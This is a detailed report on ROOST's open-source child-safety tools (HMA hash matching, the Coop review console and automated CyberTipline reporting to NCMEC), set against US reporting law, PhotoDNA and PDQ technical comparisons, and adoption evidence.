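# ROOST and open-source tools for detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material

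## Abuse-image detection before ROOST, and what the February 2025 launch promised

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit organisation that builds free software for keeping online services safe. The software is open source, so anyone may read, run and change its code. ROOST launched on 10 February 2025 at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris. Its first priority was child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Even possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. Before 2025, little of the software that companies used against CSAM was open source, and the lists of known abuse images it depends on are closely held for good reason.

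### The duty to report

Many of the largest platforms are American, so American law shapes the field. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a US company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. The report goes through NCMEC's CyberTipline, which dates from 1998, and a single report is a CyberTip. NCMEC then makes the reports available to police in the United States and abroad. In 2024 the U.S. Congress passed the REPORT Act, which added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the duty. It also raised the fines for knowingly failing to report, from between $150,000 and $300,000 to between $600,000 and $1 million depending on the provider's size, according to Thorn's *The REPORT Act explained*. (Thorn is a nonprofit that builds child-safety software.)

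*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what 15 technology firms and two nonprofits disclose about child exploitation, explains that the law does not require providers to scan for abuse material, but they must report any they become aware of. According to Thorn's *The road to Safer* (2020), a company becomes aware of it either when a user who has already seen the image complains or when the company screens uploads itself.

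This gives platforms a reason not to screen. A platform that screens takes on reviewers, paperwork and the risk of a fine if it then fails to report, while one that does not screen will have much less to report. The reporting figures are consistent with this incentive having an effect, though they do not prove it. More than 2,000 companies had registered with the CyberTipline by the time of NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, but just over 300 filed any reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of companies' reports. Some of the companies that filed nothing presumably host few images or had nothing to find, but abuse images seem unlikely to be as concentrated on a few companies' platforms as the reports are.

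### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of an uploaded file, called a hash, with the hashes of material already confirmed as abusive. A collection of these hashes is called a hash bank. The simplest kind of hash is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, which changes completely if the file changes at all. It therefore identifies only exact copies, and Microsoft has described how offenders got past it by resizing a picture or adding a small mark.

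A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. The software counts two hashes as a match when the distance between them is below a set limit. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also falsely matches more innocent images that look similar.

Matching works as well as it does because the same files circulate for years. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and NCMEC found that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos it received were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over two decades. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies.

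Hash matching cannot detect novel CSAM, meaning material that nobody has catalogued, because no bank holds its hash. To find it, a platform needs a CSAM classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* recommends that services use hashing, classifiers or both, and cites a Google estimate that about 90% of the imagery Google reports is already known. The estimate covers only what Google detected, and known images are much easier to detect, so new material could make up more than a tenth of all abuse imagery.

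Such detectors are measured by precision, the share of flagged images that are truly abusive, and recall, the share of abusive images that get flagged. High precision is hard to achieve because CSAM is rare. Microsoft once estimated that about 720,000 of the 1.8 billion images uploaded each day were illegal, or four in every 10,000. At that rate, a million uploads contain 400 abusive images. Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 360 of them, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent images. That adds roughly 1,000 false alarms, so precision is 360 out of 1,360, or about 26%. Requiring a higher score before flagging an image would reduce the false alarms but miss some of the 360. With precision this low, a person has to look at the flagged images before the company acts on them.

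### What a platform could get by early 2025

Companies had worked together on this problem for almost two decades. In June 2006, Microsoft (2006) announced that it was joining AOL, EarthLink, United Online and Yahoo to set up a Technology Coalition within NCMEC, with $1 million in initial funding. The group is now called the Tech Coalition and is an industry association that works against online child sexual exploitation.

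PhotoDNA, which became the dominant perceptual hash for matching known CSAM, followed in 2009. Microsoft Research created it and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed it further, according to Microsoft (2009). The software converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each small square. These numbers form the hash. Early users, more than 70 organisations including Facebook and Twitter, had to run the software on their own machines. Microsoft later acknowledged that this took time, money and technical expertise, and offered a cloud version that companies could call over the internet.

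The cloud version of PhotoDNA is free, but companies have to qualify for it. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* describes an online application, a case-by-case evaluation by a third party, and terms that let Microsoft monitor and audit customers' use. On 27 January 2025, two weeks before ROOST's launch, the Tech Coalition announced an expanded agreement that lets it sublicense the PhotoDNA code free of charge to members and non-members. It typically responds to requests within a week. When ROOST launched, the field's standard tool was therefore free and fairly quick to obtain, but it was still proprietary and companies had to request access.

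Google's terms were similar. *Tools for partners* describes two services that are free to approved applicants. CSAI Match compares video with fingerprints of known abuse footage, and the Content Safety API classifies images and videos not seen before. The API returns a priority for review, and the partner must examine the file and make the decision.

Thorn sold a more complete package called Safer, which combined hash matching, a classifier, a review screen and reporting to NCMEC in one interface. It went on public sale in July 2020, with Flickr, Vimeo and Slack among its customers. Platforms with enough money could therefore already buy most of what ROOST later promised to give away. The list price for *Safer Match*, the matching component alone, starts at $30,720 a year for a million files a month and rises to $186,240 a year for a hundred million. The smallest customer therefore pays about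 sixteen times as much per file as the larger one.

Meta was the exception to these requirements for permission and payment. In August 2019, when it was still called Facebook, it published the code for PDQ, a perceptual hash for photos, and for a video counterpart. Davis and Rosen (2019) said in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that they had smaller developers and nonprofits in mind. Meta later added Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA), open-source software that computes hashes and checks them against hash banks. Anyone could download these tools without applying for access. But a hashing algorithm can't identify known images without a bank of hashes to compare against, and NCMEC shares its bank with technology companies that opt in to its sharing programme, not with the public. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

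In a 2025 survey of Tech Coalition members, reported in the coalition's *Driving industry impact*, 37 companies said they used PhotoDNA, 21 used Thorn's hashing and only 13 used PDQ, even though PDQ is open. Many used several tools at once. Use of image classifiers had grown faster, from 13 members in 2022 to 41 in 2025. These companies joined an association devoted to the problem, so adoption is probably lower elsewhere.

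Matching and classifying both examine one platform's files at a time, but offenders move between platforms. Litton's *Announcing Lantern* describes how a predator meets a child on a public forum, then steers the child to private chats and other services. The Tech Coalition announced Lantern in November 2023, after a two-year pilot, to address this problem. A company that finds abuse can share a "signal" with the other participants, such as a web address, a hash or account details, and each recipient investigates on its own service before acting. Participants had shared just over two million signals by the end of 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, but only 31 companies belonged. Joining requires a thorough application on legal, ethical and security grounds and a formal agreement with the other members. That seems reasonable for a system that shares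 information about suspects, but a five-person start-up would struggle to complete the process.

### Why small platforms still went without

PhotoDNA and Google's services were free, and PDQ was free and open source, so the price of software cannot be the whole explanation, even if many could not afford Thorn's package.

Much of the work lay outside the detector. A platform had to connect it to the upload system, build a queue for flagged files, give reviewers a screen to work on, and send reports in the format NCMEC accepts. Reviewers then had to look at the abuse images. The application form in Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* includes a question about whether the company has manual review in place, so a platform without reviewers is at a disadvantage in getting the tool that would flag files for review. Testing is also difficult because, as Thorn notes, only NCMEC and law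 enforcement may keep known CSAM in the United States, so a developer cannot collect real examples to check that the system works. Microsoft gives PhotoDNA customers harmless images that trigger a simulated match.

Know-how was scarce too, as large companies had solved these problems but kept their solutions private. Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, had previously worked on products at Snap, Grindr and Google. She told Platformer that most of the engineers and product managers ROOST interviewed were frustrated at building safety tools from scratch at every company, with no reliable open-source components to start from (*An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, 2025). The Tech Coalition ran a free programme that gave smaller firms consultations, guides to hashing and reporting, and a route to a PhotoDNA licence (*Pathways*), but the firms still had to write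 the software themselves.

Platforms that bought safety tools from a vendor could lose them with little notice. Smyte, a start-up that scanned client platforms for abuse, spam and other harms, was one of the few such vendors when Twitter bought it in 2018. Twitter cut off Smyte's customers half an hour after announcing the purchase. One of them, Discord, had to build its own safety systems. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, found that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same systems and kept them proprietary. Smith went on to chair ROOST's board.

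Some companies chose to go without detection tools. Apple developed a perceptual hash called NeuralHash but dropped its plan to use it after critics objected. NCMEC lists the objections to such plans: screening intrudes on users' privacy, false matches can implicate innocent people, and someone could tamper with a hash list to block material other than CSAM. Free software does little to address the privacy objection. Open code might help with the tampering objection, since outsiders could inspect the matching, but they still couldn't inspect the list.

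### The launch in Paris

ROOST's launch press release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), promised "free, open-source, and easy-to-use tools to detect, review, and report" CSAM. The founding partners were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; the companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox; and four philanthropic organisations, the Knight Foundation, AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute. Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics had incubated the project. ROOST put its funding for the first four years at more than $27 million, while its president, the Columbia professor Camille François, gave a figure of $28 million; both come to roughly $7 million a year. In *Launching ROOST*, François stressed that the organisation was not a corporate membership body and thanked a longer list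 of launch partners, including Microsoft, the Tech Coalition and the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which develops software for child-safety teams and investigators.

Platformer reported that ROOST planned three kinds of tool. The first would identify, remove and report CSAM. The second would be classifiers for harms in various media. Roblox had already contributed one that detects abuse, racism and sexual content in speech. The third would be infrastructure, such as consoles for moderators with features to reduce the mental toll of the work. ROOST would leave each platform to set its own content rules. The partners had agreed to use the tools and to contribute code back.

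In a statement for the launch, Schmidt said child safety was a priority because small companies and nonprofits lacked technologies that larger ones had. The nature of the material probably mattered as much. CSAM is illegal almost everywhere, US companies all report it to the same place under the same statute, and a common list of confirmed examples already existed. Platforms disagree about what counts as harassment or misinformation, which would soon complicate a shared tool for either. CSAM was also the category least exposed to the political attacks on content moderation that Platformer described that month.

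### What remained unclear

The launch gave few details about how the detection would work. BOOM, in *Google, OpenAI, and Allies Team Up to Tackle CSAM Using AI Technology*, found little beyond the use of large language models and an intention to "unify" existing measures. PhotoDNA appears in neither the press release nor François's letter, although Microsoft was a launch partner. This was a substantial gap, because ROOST could not publish Microsoft's proprietary code as its own. It could build an interface for licence-holders to connect PhotoDNA, leaving the application process unchanged, or it could build on PDQ. But software cannot compare a PDQ hash with a PhotoDNA hash, so the usefulness of the second option would depend on the supply of PDQ hashes from NCMEC and others. Meta, which had written PDQ and HMA, was not among the partners, nor were Reddit and Snap.

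Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, thought those absences could keep ROOST from setting standards for the whole industry. She also doubted whether small developers and nonprofits would have the expertise to adapt the tools, and suggested training, grants or dedicated technical support. ROOST had in fact promised hands-on help from technical teams, without saying how many organisations it could serve. (Khan's publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it and ROOST both receive Knight Foundation money.)

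Some of the funders were also platforms with reporting duties. Google files CyberTips and, according to its *Transparency Report*, has contributed more than 2.6 million hashes to NCMEC's database. Discord, Roblox and OpenAI are US companies under the same statute. Engadget reported in *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* that partner companies would supply technical expertise as well as money. Their experience is valuable, and few others have it. They also have an interest in what regulators accept as adequate detection, and widely used free tools could set that standard. The philanthropies among the founders offer some counterweight, but it is hard to judge how much because ROOST's press release gave the total raised, not each funder's contribution.

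## 2025 to early 2026: matching known images with open software

ROOST wrote little matching software in its first year. It took over user support for HMA, bought a review console from a start-up and connected the two. This meant that ROOST's tools would match images with PDQ rather than PhotoDNA, a choice left open at the launch.

### Assembling the tools

The UMass Rescue Lab, one of the launch partners, has developed forensic methods for investigators of online child exploitation since 2008. It said it was working with ROOST because most free tools relied on older technology without machine learning, and commercial tools cost more than most organisations had budgeted for. The lab promised to develop and publish free software for child-safety teams, though it named no product or date in its announcement. The lab's criticism of free tools also applies to HMA, since neither of the hashes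 it computes for ROOST's console uses machine learning.

In June 2025 ROOST took over the HMA office hours from the Tech Coalition. In these calls, companies installing the software can get help and meet other users. According to ROOST's *Meetings*, the calls last an hour and take place every other Wednesday. The calls address the shortage of know-how that had kept small platforms from using free code. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* reports that new platforms have since adopted HMA, without naming or counting them. In early 2026 *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, by ROOST staff members Blaede and Bertucio, still described ROOST's role in HMA as "community & office hours". By the second half of the year ROOST counted itself among the software's core maintainers.

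On 31 July ROOST (2025) announced two tools, Osprey and Coop. Discord built and donated Osprey, which lets safety teams investigate patterns of behaviour across a platform and act on them with automated rules. Coop is a console for reviewing flagged content. It began as the product of Cove, a start-up whose customers included Notion. ROOST bought Cove's intellectual property with philanthropic money, and the law firm Perkins Coie worked for free.

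The purchase saved ROOST from designing a console from scratch, but other organisations could not have run Cove's code unchanged. Cove had hosted the product for its clients, with analytics that worked only with Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, and other parts that depended on Amazon's cloud services. ROOST spent several months making the analytics work with open-source databases, replacing the Amazon services with a set-up that runs on any server, restructuring the data for a single organisation, and writing documentation for people new to the code. It released the result as Coop V.0 in February 2026, a year after the Paris launch, with a built-in connection to HMA.

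### From upload to match

Meta released HMA in December 2022 as it took the chair of GIFCT, an industry body against terrorist content online, hoping mainly to slow the spread of terrorist images and videos (Meta, 2022). The software works the same way for any kind of harm, because what it finds depends on the hash banks a platform connects to it.

ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide for Coop's users, describes how HMA works with Coop. A platform runs its own copy of HMA and enters its address in Coop's settings. When someone uploads a file, the platform sends it to Coop and HMA computes a hash, using PDQ for an image and MD5 for a video. HMA compares this hash with the ones in the platform's banks, and the platform can use any match as a signal in its rules. A "proactive" rule checks uploads that nobody has reported and can put matches straight into the queue for reports to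 NCMEC. A "routing" rule applies to users' reports and sends those with a match to the same queue.

A platform needs no permission to build its own banks. For example, it can bank images it has already removed for breaking its rules, so that moderators do not have to judge them again. To use NCMEC's list, it must request a username and password from NCMEC, which grants either read-only access or the right to add entries as well. Blaede and Bertucio complained about the long approval processes that owners of industry tools impose. Platforms can use HMA without such a process, but they still need NCMEC's approval to use its list.

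Once the platform has its credentials, HMA fetches updates from NCMEC every five minutes by default. NCMEC's system returns the entries that members have added, changed or withdrawn in a given period, so a platform can drop mistaken hashes as well as add new ones. Members can also vote for or against each other's hashes, giving a reason when they vote against. All the matching happens on the platform's own servers, so the platform does not have to send users' images to another company for checking.

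### How PDQ decides that two images match

PDQ reduces an image to 256 bits. According to a description on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software packages, the program first shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to greyscale, then smooths it and reduces it to 64 by 64. Next it applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and keeps a 16-by-16 block of values for the coarsest patterns. Each of these 256 values becomes 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise. Recompressing a photo mostly disturbs fine detail, which PDQ discards, so few bits change.

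The distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. For unrelated images it averages 128, since two random 256-bit strings differ in about half their bits. Meta's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, defines a match as a distance of 31 or less. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives the recommended limit as 30. The discrepancy hardly matters, because good-quality hashes contain as many 1s as 0s, so the distance between two of them is always even and cannot be 31.

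In the table below, the original's bits are the first bits of a sample hash published with another package on pkg.go.dev. The other two rows are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Image | First 16 of 256 bits | Differing bits among these 16 | Differing bits among all 256 | Match at 31 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1110 0111 0111 1011 | – | – | – |
| Recompressed copy | 1110 0011 0111 1011 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
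| Unrelated image | 1000 0100 1110 1101 | 8 | 128 | No |

If the bits were coin tosses, the standard deviation of the distance would be 8, and a distance of 31 would be twelve standard deviations below the average. The chance of a false match would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The true rate must be higher, because the bits in hashes of real photographs are less random. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits are more often 1 than 0, or the reverse, particularly among abuse images, and they suggest that pictures of one genre tend to share features. Very plain images are a particular problem because they contain little detail for PDQ to use. PDQ therefore also computes a quality score, and the package that supplied the sample hash comes with advice to discard any result scoring below 50.

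The distance of 2 for the recompressed copy is realistic. Dalins and colleagues, of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten police investigations. Officers had reviewed every image and marked it as child exploitation material, and few researchers can test on such real examples. When the team saved each image in a randomly chosen format, 99.96% of the copies stayed within the limit of 30. Almost 95% had the same hash as the original, and another 5% were at a distance of 2. PDQ also handled resizing well, except for very small thumbnails. However, people who deliberately alter an image can defeat PDQ and other perceptual hashes.

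### PDQ compared with PhotoDNA

Anyone can read PDQ's code, but Microsoft has never fully disclosed how PhotoDNA works. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) gives a probable account based on public information. The software reduces an image to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and records four numbers for each, describing how brightness changes across it. The resulting hash of 144 numbers takes up 144 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for PDQ. Steinebach knew of no official threshold for deciding that two PhotoDNA hashes match, so users have to choose their own.

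He tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a deliberately hard set. With a limit of 150 on his distance scale, almost 99% of recompressed copies matched their originals and no two different photographs matched. Raising the limit to 225 matched 99.9% of the copies, but 0.3% of the photographs then matched a different one. He recommended a limit between 150 and 175, and perhaps lower for a service that checks billions of images. He also doubted the widely repeated figure of less than one false match in a trillion, which he traces to NCMEC. He suspected that it rested partly on mathematical assumptions, which can easily produce tiny numbers, as in the coin-toss calculation for PDQ.

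The 99.96% and 99% figures do not show that PDQ is more accurate than PhotoDNA, because the two tests used different images, different alterations and limits that are not equivalent. McKeown and Buchanan, who tested PDQ, Apple's NeuralHash and other perceptual hashes on a million images, noted how little evaluation of such methods had been published. Both PDQ and PhotoDNA seem to work well on ordinary re-saved copies, and differences in access and compatibility probably matter more than accuracy to a platform choosing between them.

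PDQ is clearly more accessible than PhotoDNA. Dalins and colleagues noted in 2019 that PhotoDNA's licence largely confined it to organisations dealing directly with child abuse material, which they thought made it less useful to police working on other crimes. A platform can use PDQ for any purpose, including matching stills from terrorist videos or pictures on its own banned list.

### Which hashes NCMEC's list contains

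PhotoDNA is more compatible, because HMA can match an image only if its entry in the list includes a PDQ hash. NCMEC's technical documentation lists five image formats: MD5, SHA-1, PhotoDNA, PDQ and one from the company NetClean. PDQ is optional. The specification for the data that members download marks only one image format, PhotoDNA, as always present, although members who submit an entry need to supply only one hash of any type.

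Other descriptions also suggest that PhotoDNA is the common format. Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* describes a list to which NCMEC, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, contribute. It mentions MD5, SHA-1 and PhotoDNA but not PDQ. IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* describes an agreement to share PhotoDNA hashes, made when NCMEC's platform held about 3.5 million hashes. The platform now holds far more, so the mix of formats may have changed.

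None of these sources gives the number of entries with a PDQ hash, which is the most important unknown about HMA for a small platform. The platform could install everything correctly, update every five minutes and still miss a well-known image because the image's entry has only a PhotoDNA hash. A PhotoDNA hash cannot be converted into a PDQ hash, so someone who holds the image has to compute the PDQ hash from it. NCMEC's system lets a member add a hash to an existing entry only if that member submitted the entry. Adding the missing PDQ hashes therefore depends on the organisations that submitted the entries, and ROOST cannot do it by improving its software.

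Davis and Rosen announced PDQ in 2019 as another layer of defence for companies that already used a different matching system. That description still seems right for a platform with a PhotoDNA licence, but a small platform that picks HMA because it is open gets only the PDQ layer.

### Why video is harder

ROOST's guide describes both PDQ and MD5 as perceptual fingerprints and states that known content will match reliably even after slight modification. This is true of PDQ matching for images but not of MD5 matching for video. MD5 is a cryptographic hash, so it matches only exact copies. Re-encoding a video changes its bytes, even if a viewer would notice no difference. Many services convert files when people share them, so this often happens without any intent to evade detection. HMA's MD5 matching will therefore miss a known video that another service has re-encoded.

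ROOST does not explain why it chose MD5, but coverage may be part of the reason. Under NCMEC's specification, MD5 is the only fingerprint that every downloaded video entry has. Perceptual video hashes are optional and too large to send with the rest of the entry. NCMEC's *Working with Large Fingerprints* lists four types that its system can hold, and members have to fetch each one as a separate file.

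One of the four is TMK+PDQF, which Meta made open source alongside PDQ. The program converts a video to 15 frames a second, computes a variant of the PDQ hash for each frame, and combines these into averages that also record how the picture changes over time. Each video's hash takes up 258 kilobytes, so a million videos would need about 258 gigabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for a million MD5 hashes. To save work, the program first compares only a one-kilobyte average from each video, and compares the rest if those are similar enough.

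Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos from the same police investigations. It matched every copy re-encoded at a lower bitrate, and it also performed well when they changed the format or halved the picture size. MD5 would have missed all of these copies. These results suggest that adding a perceptual video hash might be the most useful way to improve HMA's coverage of known material, and an open-source one has existed since 2019.

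A platform would still need to know which video hash to choose. *PHVSpec*, a white paper funded by the Tech Coalition, defines a benchmark for comparing perceptual video hashes and applies it to several systems. The benchmark covers diverse scenarios, and outsiders can repeat the tests. Repeatability is especially valuable here because one leading algorithm is secret and companies have mostly had to take accuracy figures on trust. The coalition hopes such benchmarks will help the industry make its hashes faster, more reliable and more accurate.

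### A ready-made service for small businesses

In April 2025 the IWF launched Image Intercept, a matching service for small companies and start-ups, with funding from the UK's Home Office. It gave them free access to a database of 2,883,015 hashes, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages* (2025). Companies have to apply, and the IWF reviews whether they are eligible. The free version covers up to a million checks a month, according to the IWF's *Image Intercept*.

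Image Intercept is not open source. It uses PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes and a perceptual hash from the company Videntifier. Unlike HMA, it can match the many entries that have only a PhotoDNA hash, and it can match videos that are not exact copies. Its users also have much less to install, but they depend on the IWF's approval and may use the tool only to detect known child sexual abuse material.

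The IWF reports that the service checked 12,607,541 images and videos in 2025 and found 16,339 confirmed matches. About 13 in every 10,000 files matched, roughly three times the share of illegal images that Microsoft once estimated for uploads in general. The IWF designed the service partly for high-risk platforms, which may explain the difference. One user, the image host Zupimages, said authorities had previously suspended its service over abuse material. These figures are better evidence of use by small platforms than anything in ROOST's account of HMA, and they suggest that many such platforms will accept a closed tool if it is free and easy to install.

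On 23 December, ROOST (2025) reviewed its first ten months and admitted that open-source versions of several urgently needed tools, particularly for child safety, were still missing. Coop came out two months later and supplied one of them, a free way to send hash matches to human reviewers. Its matching features were still basic. ROOST's roadmap for the second half of 2026 lists as future work managing a bank's contents fully within Coop, recording false matches by source and adjusting how matching behaves. Shen, in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, also reported "repeated pleas" from users for an openly licensed classifier that could detect novel CSAM, which no hash bank can do.

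## June 2026: reviewing flagged accounts and reporting them to NCMEC

After a hash match, someone still has to look at the file, decide what to do about the uploader, and send a report that investigators can use. ROOST released the first full version of Coop, its tool for this work, in June 2026. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes simpler installation, rewritten documentation and a settings screen for options that administrators previously had to change in the database. The release also added IP addresses to reports, which may be the most useful change for investigators because it can help them locate a suspect.

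### From a flagged photo to a filed report

When HMA matches a photo with an entry on NCMEC's list, the platform's rules can send the photo to a separate queue for NCMEC cases. ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)* lists three other routes into this queue: a classifier gives a new image a high score, a user reports a post as CSAM, or a moderator working on another case moves a post there by hand. A platform can have a person check classifier results in a preliminary queue first. Users' reports of CSAM skip the ordinary routing rules and go straight to the NCMEC queue.

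Coop then looks up who posted the photo. If that user already has an open case, Coop adds the photo to it. Otherwise, it opens a new case and gathers every image and video associated with the user on the platform. The reviewer therefore judges the whole account, and NCMEC receives one report instead of one for each file.

The reviewer chooses one of NCMEC's eight incident types, such as online enticement or child sex trafficking. This photo would go under the type for possessing, making or distributing abuse images. Each file in the report also needs a classification of A1, A2, B1 or B2. The letter is A if the child has not reached puberty and B if the child is going through it. The number is 1 if the file shows explicit sexual activity and 2 if it shows only nudity or sexual posing.

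Labels add detail that helps NCMEC set priorities. For example, "viral" marks a file that is spreading rapidly, and "potentialMeme" marks one that the user seems to have shared without malicious intent. "generativeAi" marks a file that the reviewer believes is AI-generated. This label can keep investigators from searching for a child who does not exist, but reviewers can get it wrong because a realistic generated image can be hard to tell from a photograph.

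When the reviewer submits the case, Coop carries out the remaining steps, which ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline* sets out:

1. Coop asks the platform's own server for more details, such as the user's email addresses, screen name and IP addresses.
2. It assembles the report from the incident type, the time, the platform's contact details and what it knows about the suspect and any identifiable victim. A report can carry a high-priority mark if abuse is happening now.
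3. It sends the report to NCMEC, which returns a report number.
4. It uploads each photo and video with its classification and labels, followed by any supporting files. If the case involves messages, it also uploads a copy of each conversation.
5. It finalises the report with NCMEC and saves a copy in the platform's database.
6. It sends the report number to the platform's server so that the platform can preserve the user's data.

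If NCMEC's system is down, Coop retries up to ten times, as long as the reviewer made the decision within the past 30 days. If every file in the case is missing, Coop does not file a report or retry. A platform that deletes abuse images as soon as it detects them could therefore end up with no report. The legal duty to report depends on what the company knows, so its staff would presumably have to file one by hand.

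### What the platform has to supply

The code is open, but a platform must register with NCMEC and get a username and password before it can file reports. It also needs credentials for NCMEC's separate hash-sharing system. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* explains that NCMEC may issue one account for both systems or one for each.

Coop sends reports to NCMEC's test system until an administrator switches it to the live one. This default is sensible because NCMEC can revoke the credentials of a platform that sends live reports from unapproved software. But NCMEC discards test reports, so if the administrator forgets to change the setting, the platform could file reports for weeks without anyone investigating them.

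The platform must also write some software of its own. Alex Garnett, who works at the social network Bluesky, installed Coop 1.0 and discussed it with Shen on Off Protocol's podcast *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. He was pleased that it now needed about 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 20, and estimated that renting a server with that much memory would cost roughly $10 a month. But he found no ready-made example of how to get a platform's posts into Coop, and Shen agreed that the documentation still lacked one.

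The platform also has to build the server that supplies details about users. ROOST calls this server optional but strongly recommends it. Without it, a report contains only the user's ID and whatever the platform had already sent to Coop. That can include an IP address only if the platform sends addresses with its posts and has told Coop which field holds them. To switch reporting on, Coop requires only the NCMEC credentials, a company name and a link to the company's legal terms. A platform could therefore meet all of Coop's requirements and still file reports that don't indicate which country the suspect is in.

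The platform must also preserve the evidence, and the REPORT Act extended how long companies must keep reported content to one year. After filing a live report, Coop notifies the platform's server and checks that the server acknowledged the message, but it does not store the evidence for the year or check that the platform has done so. Companies that do not want to run Coop themselves can use a hosted version from Musubi, according to ROOST's *Coop*, though they would still need NCMEC's approval and people to review the files.

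Those reviewers need training and protection from the effects of the work. Coop blurs images and videos by default, and a reviewer hovers over an image to see it clearly. ROOST explains that Coop can also show everything in greyscale and mute videos. Shen told Off Protocol that she wants to add a short puzzle game similar to Tetris to help reviewers reset after difficult material. These features reduce accidental exposure, but a reviewer must still see each reported file well enough to judge the child's age. Gathering all of a user's files may also require one reviewer to view more abuse material.

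### Why NCMEC cannot act on some reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. More than 10% of the companies' reports, or over two million, contained too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place, compared with more than 8% in 2024. US federal agencies can see these reports, but NCMEC cannot refer them to a police force in the right area.

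Amazon AI Services may account for about half of the problem. It filed 1.1 million reports of suspected CSAM in AI training data, with no actionable information about offenders or victims. Coop would probably not have helped much with these reports, because it builds each report around a user, and a training dataset may not be linked to one.

NCMEC also named Zoom, Grindr, Character Technologies and eight other companies whose reports mostly lacked a usable location. Several of these companies can afford engineers, so missing software is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reports can improve quickly once a company changes what it sends, and NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI in the first months of 2026. This supports ROOST's decision to work with NCMEC on the fields that Coop includes by default, although a default field helps little if the platform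 doesn't supply the data.

Five companies file most of the reports. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) attributes much of this concentration to a lack of tools and warns that stricter laws without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply. That is plausible, but free software would do little to persuade companies that prefer not to look for abuse material because they would have to report what they find.

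If ROOST is right, wider use of Coop will increase the number of reports even if abuse does not increase. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that report counts measure neither the prevalence of a crime nor the number of children abused. Changes in the law have also affected the counts. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made such reports mandatory.

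By contrast, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% when EU law first barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for CSAM in December 2020, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself surely did not fall by that much. A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired on 3 April 2026. Coop could also reduce the number of reports from some platforms, because it combines files that a platform might previously have reported one by one.

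### Evidence from adopters

The most detailed evidence of Coop in use comes from Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users include children. Its six reviewers handled about 5,600 cases of all kinds in one week. Before adopting Coop, Kyodo's staff had to file every NCMEC report by hand. With Coop, they filed 19 in less than two weeks, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). ROOST also organised a working session between Kyodo and NCMEC to improve the reports, but it may struggle to do this for every platform if hundreds adopt Coop.

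Kyodo pays $260 a month, or $3,120 a year, for the servers and databases that run Coop. That is about a tenth of the lowest list price for Thorn's matching component alone, though Kyodo's figure excludes reviewers' pay and engineers' time. This is good evidence that a small team can afford to run Coop and file reports with it.

The evidence that Coop finds more abuse is weaker. ROOST states that the 19 threats would otherwise have gone undetected, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison, and Kyodo must already have been finding some cases because it was reporting them by hand. A diagram of Kyodo's system includes OpenAI's Moderation API, a general content classifier, but not HMA, so the 19 cases may not be evidence of how well hash matching works.

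Another adopter, which ROOST does not name, serves tens of millions of users and estimates that moving to Coop cut its "annual safety tooling costs" by about 95%. In November, ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) described this as a 95% cut in the safety team's costs, which would be a much larger claim if it included salaries. The June wording seems more likely to be right, since Coop replaces software but still needs people to review the cases. Neither version gives a dollar amount or specifies whether the estimate includes the cost of running Coop.

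The information about both adopters comes from ROOST, which has an interest in promoting its software. That information does not show how accurately either adopter detects CSAM, how much either misses, or whether any report helped police protect a child.

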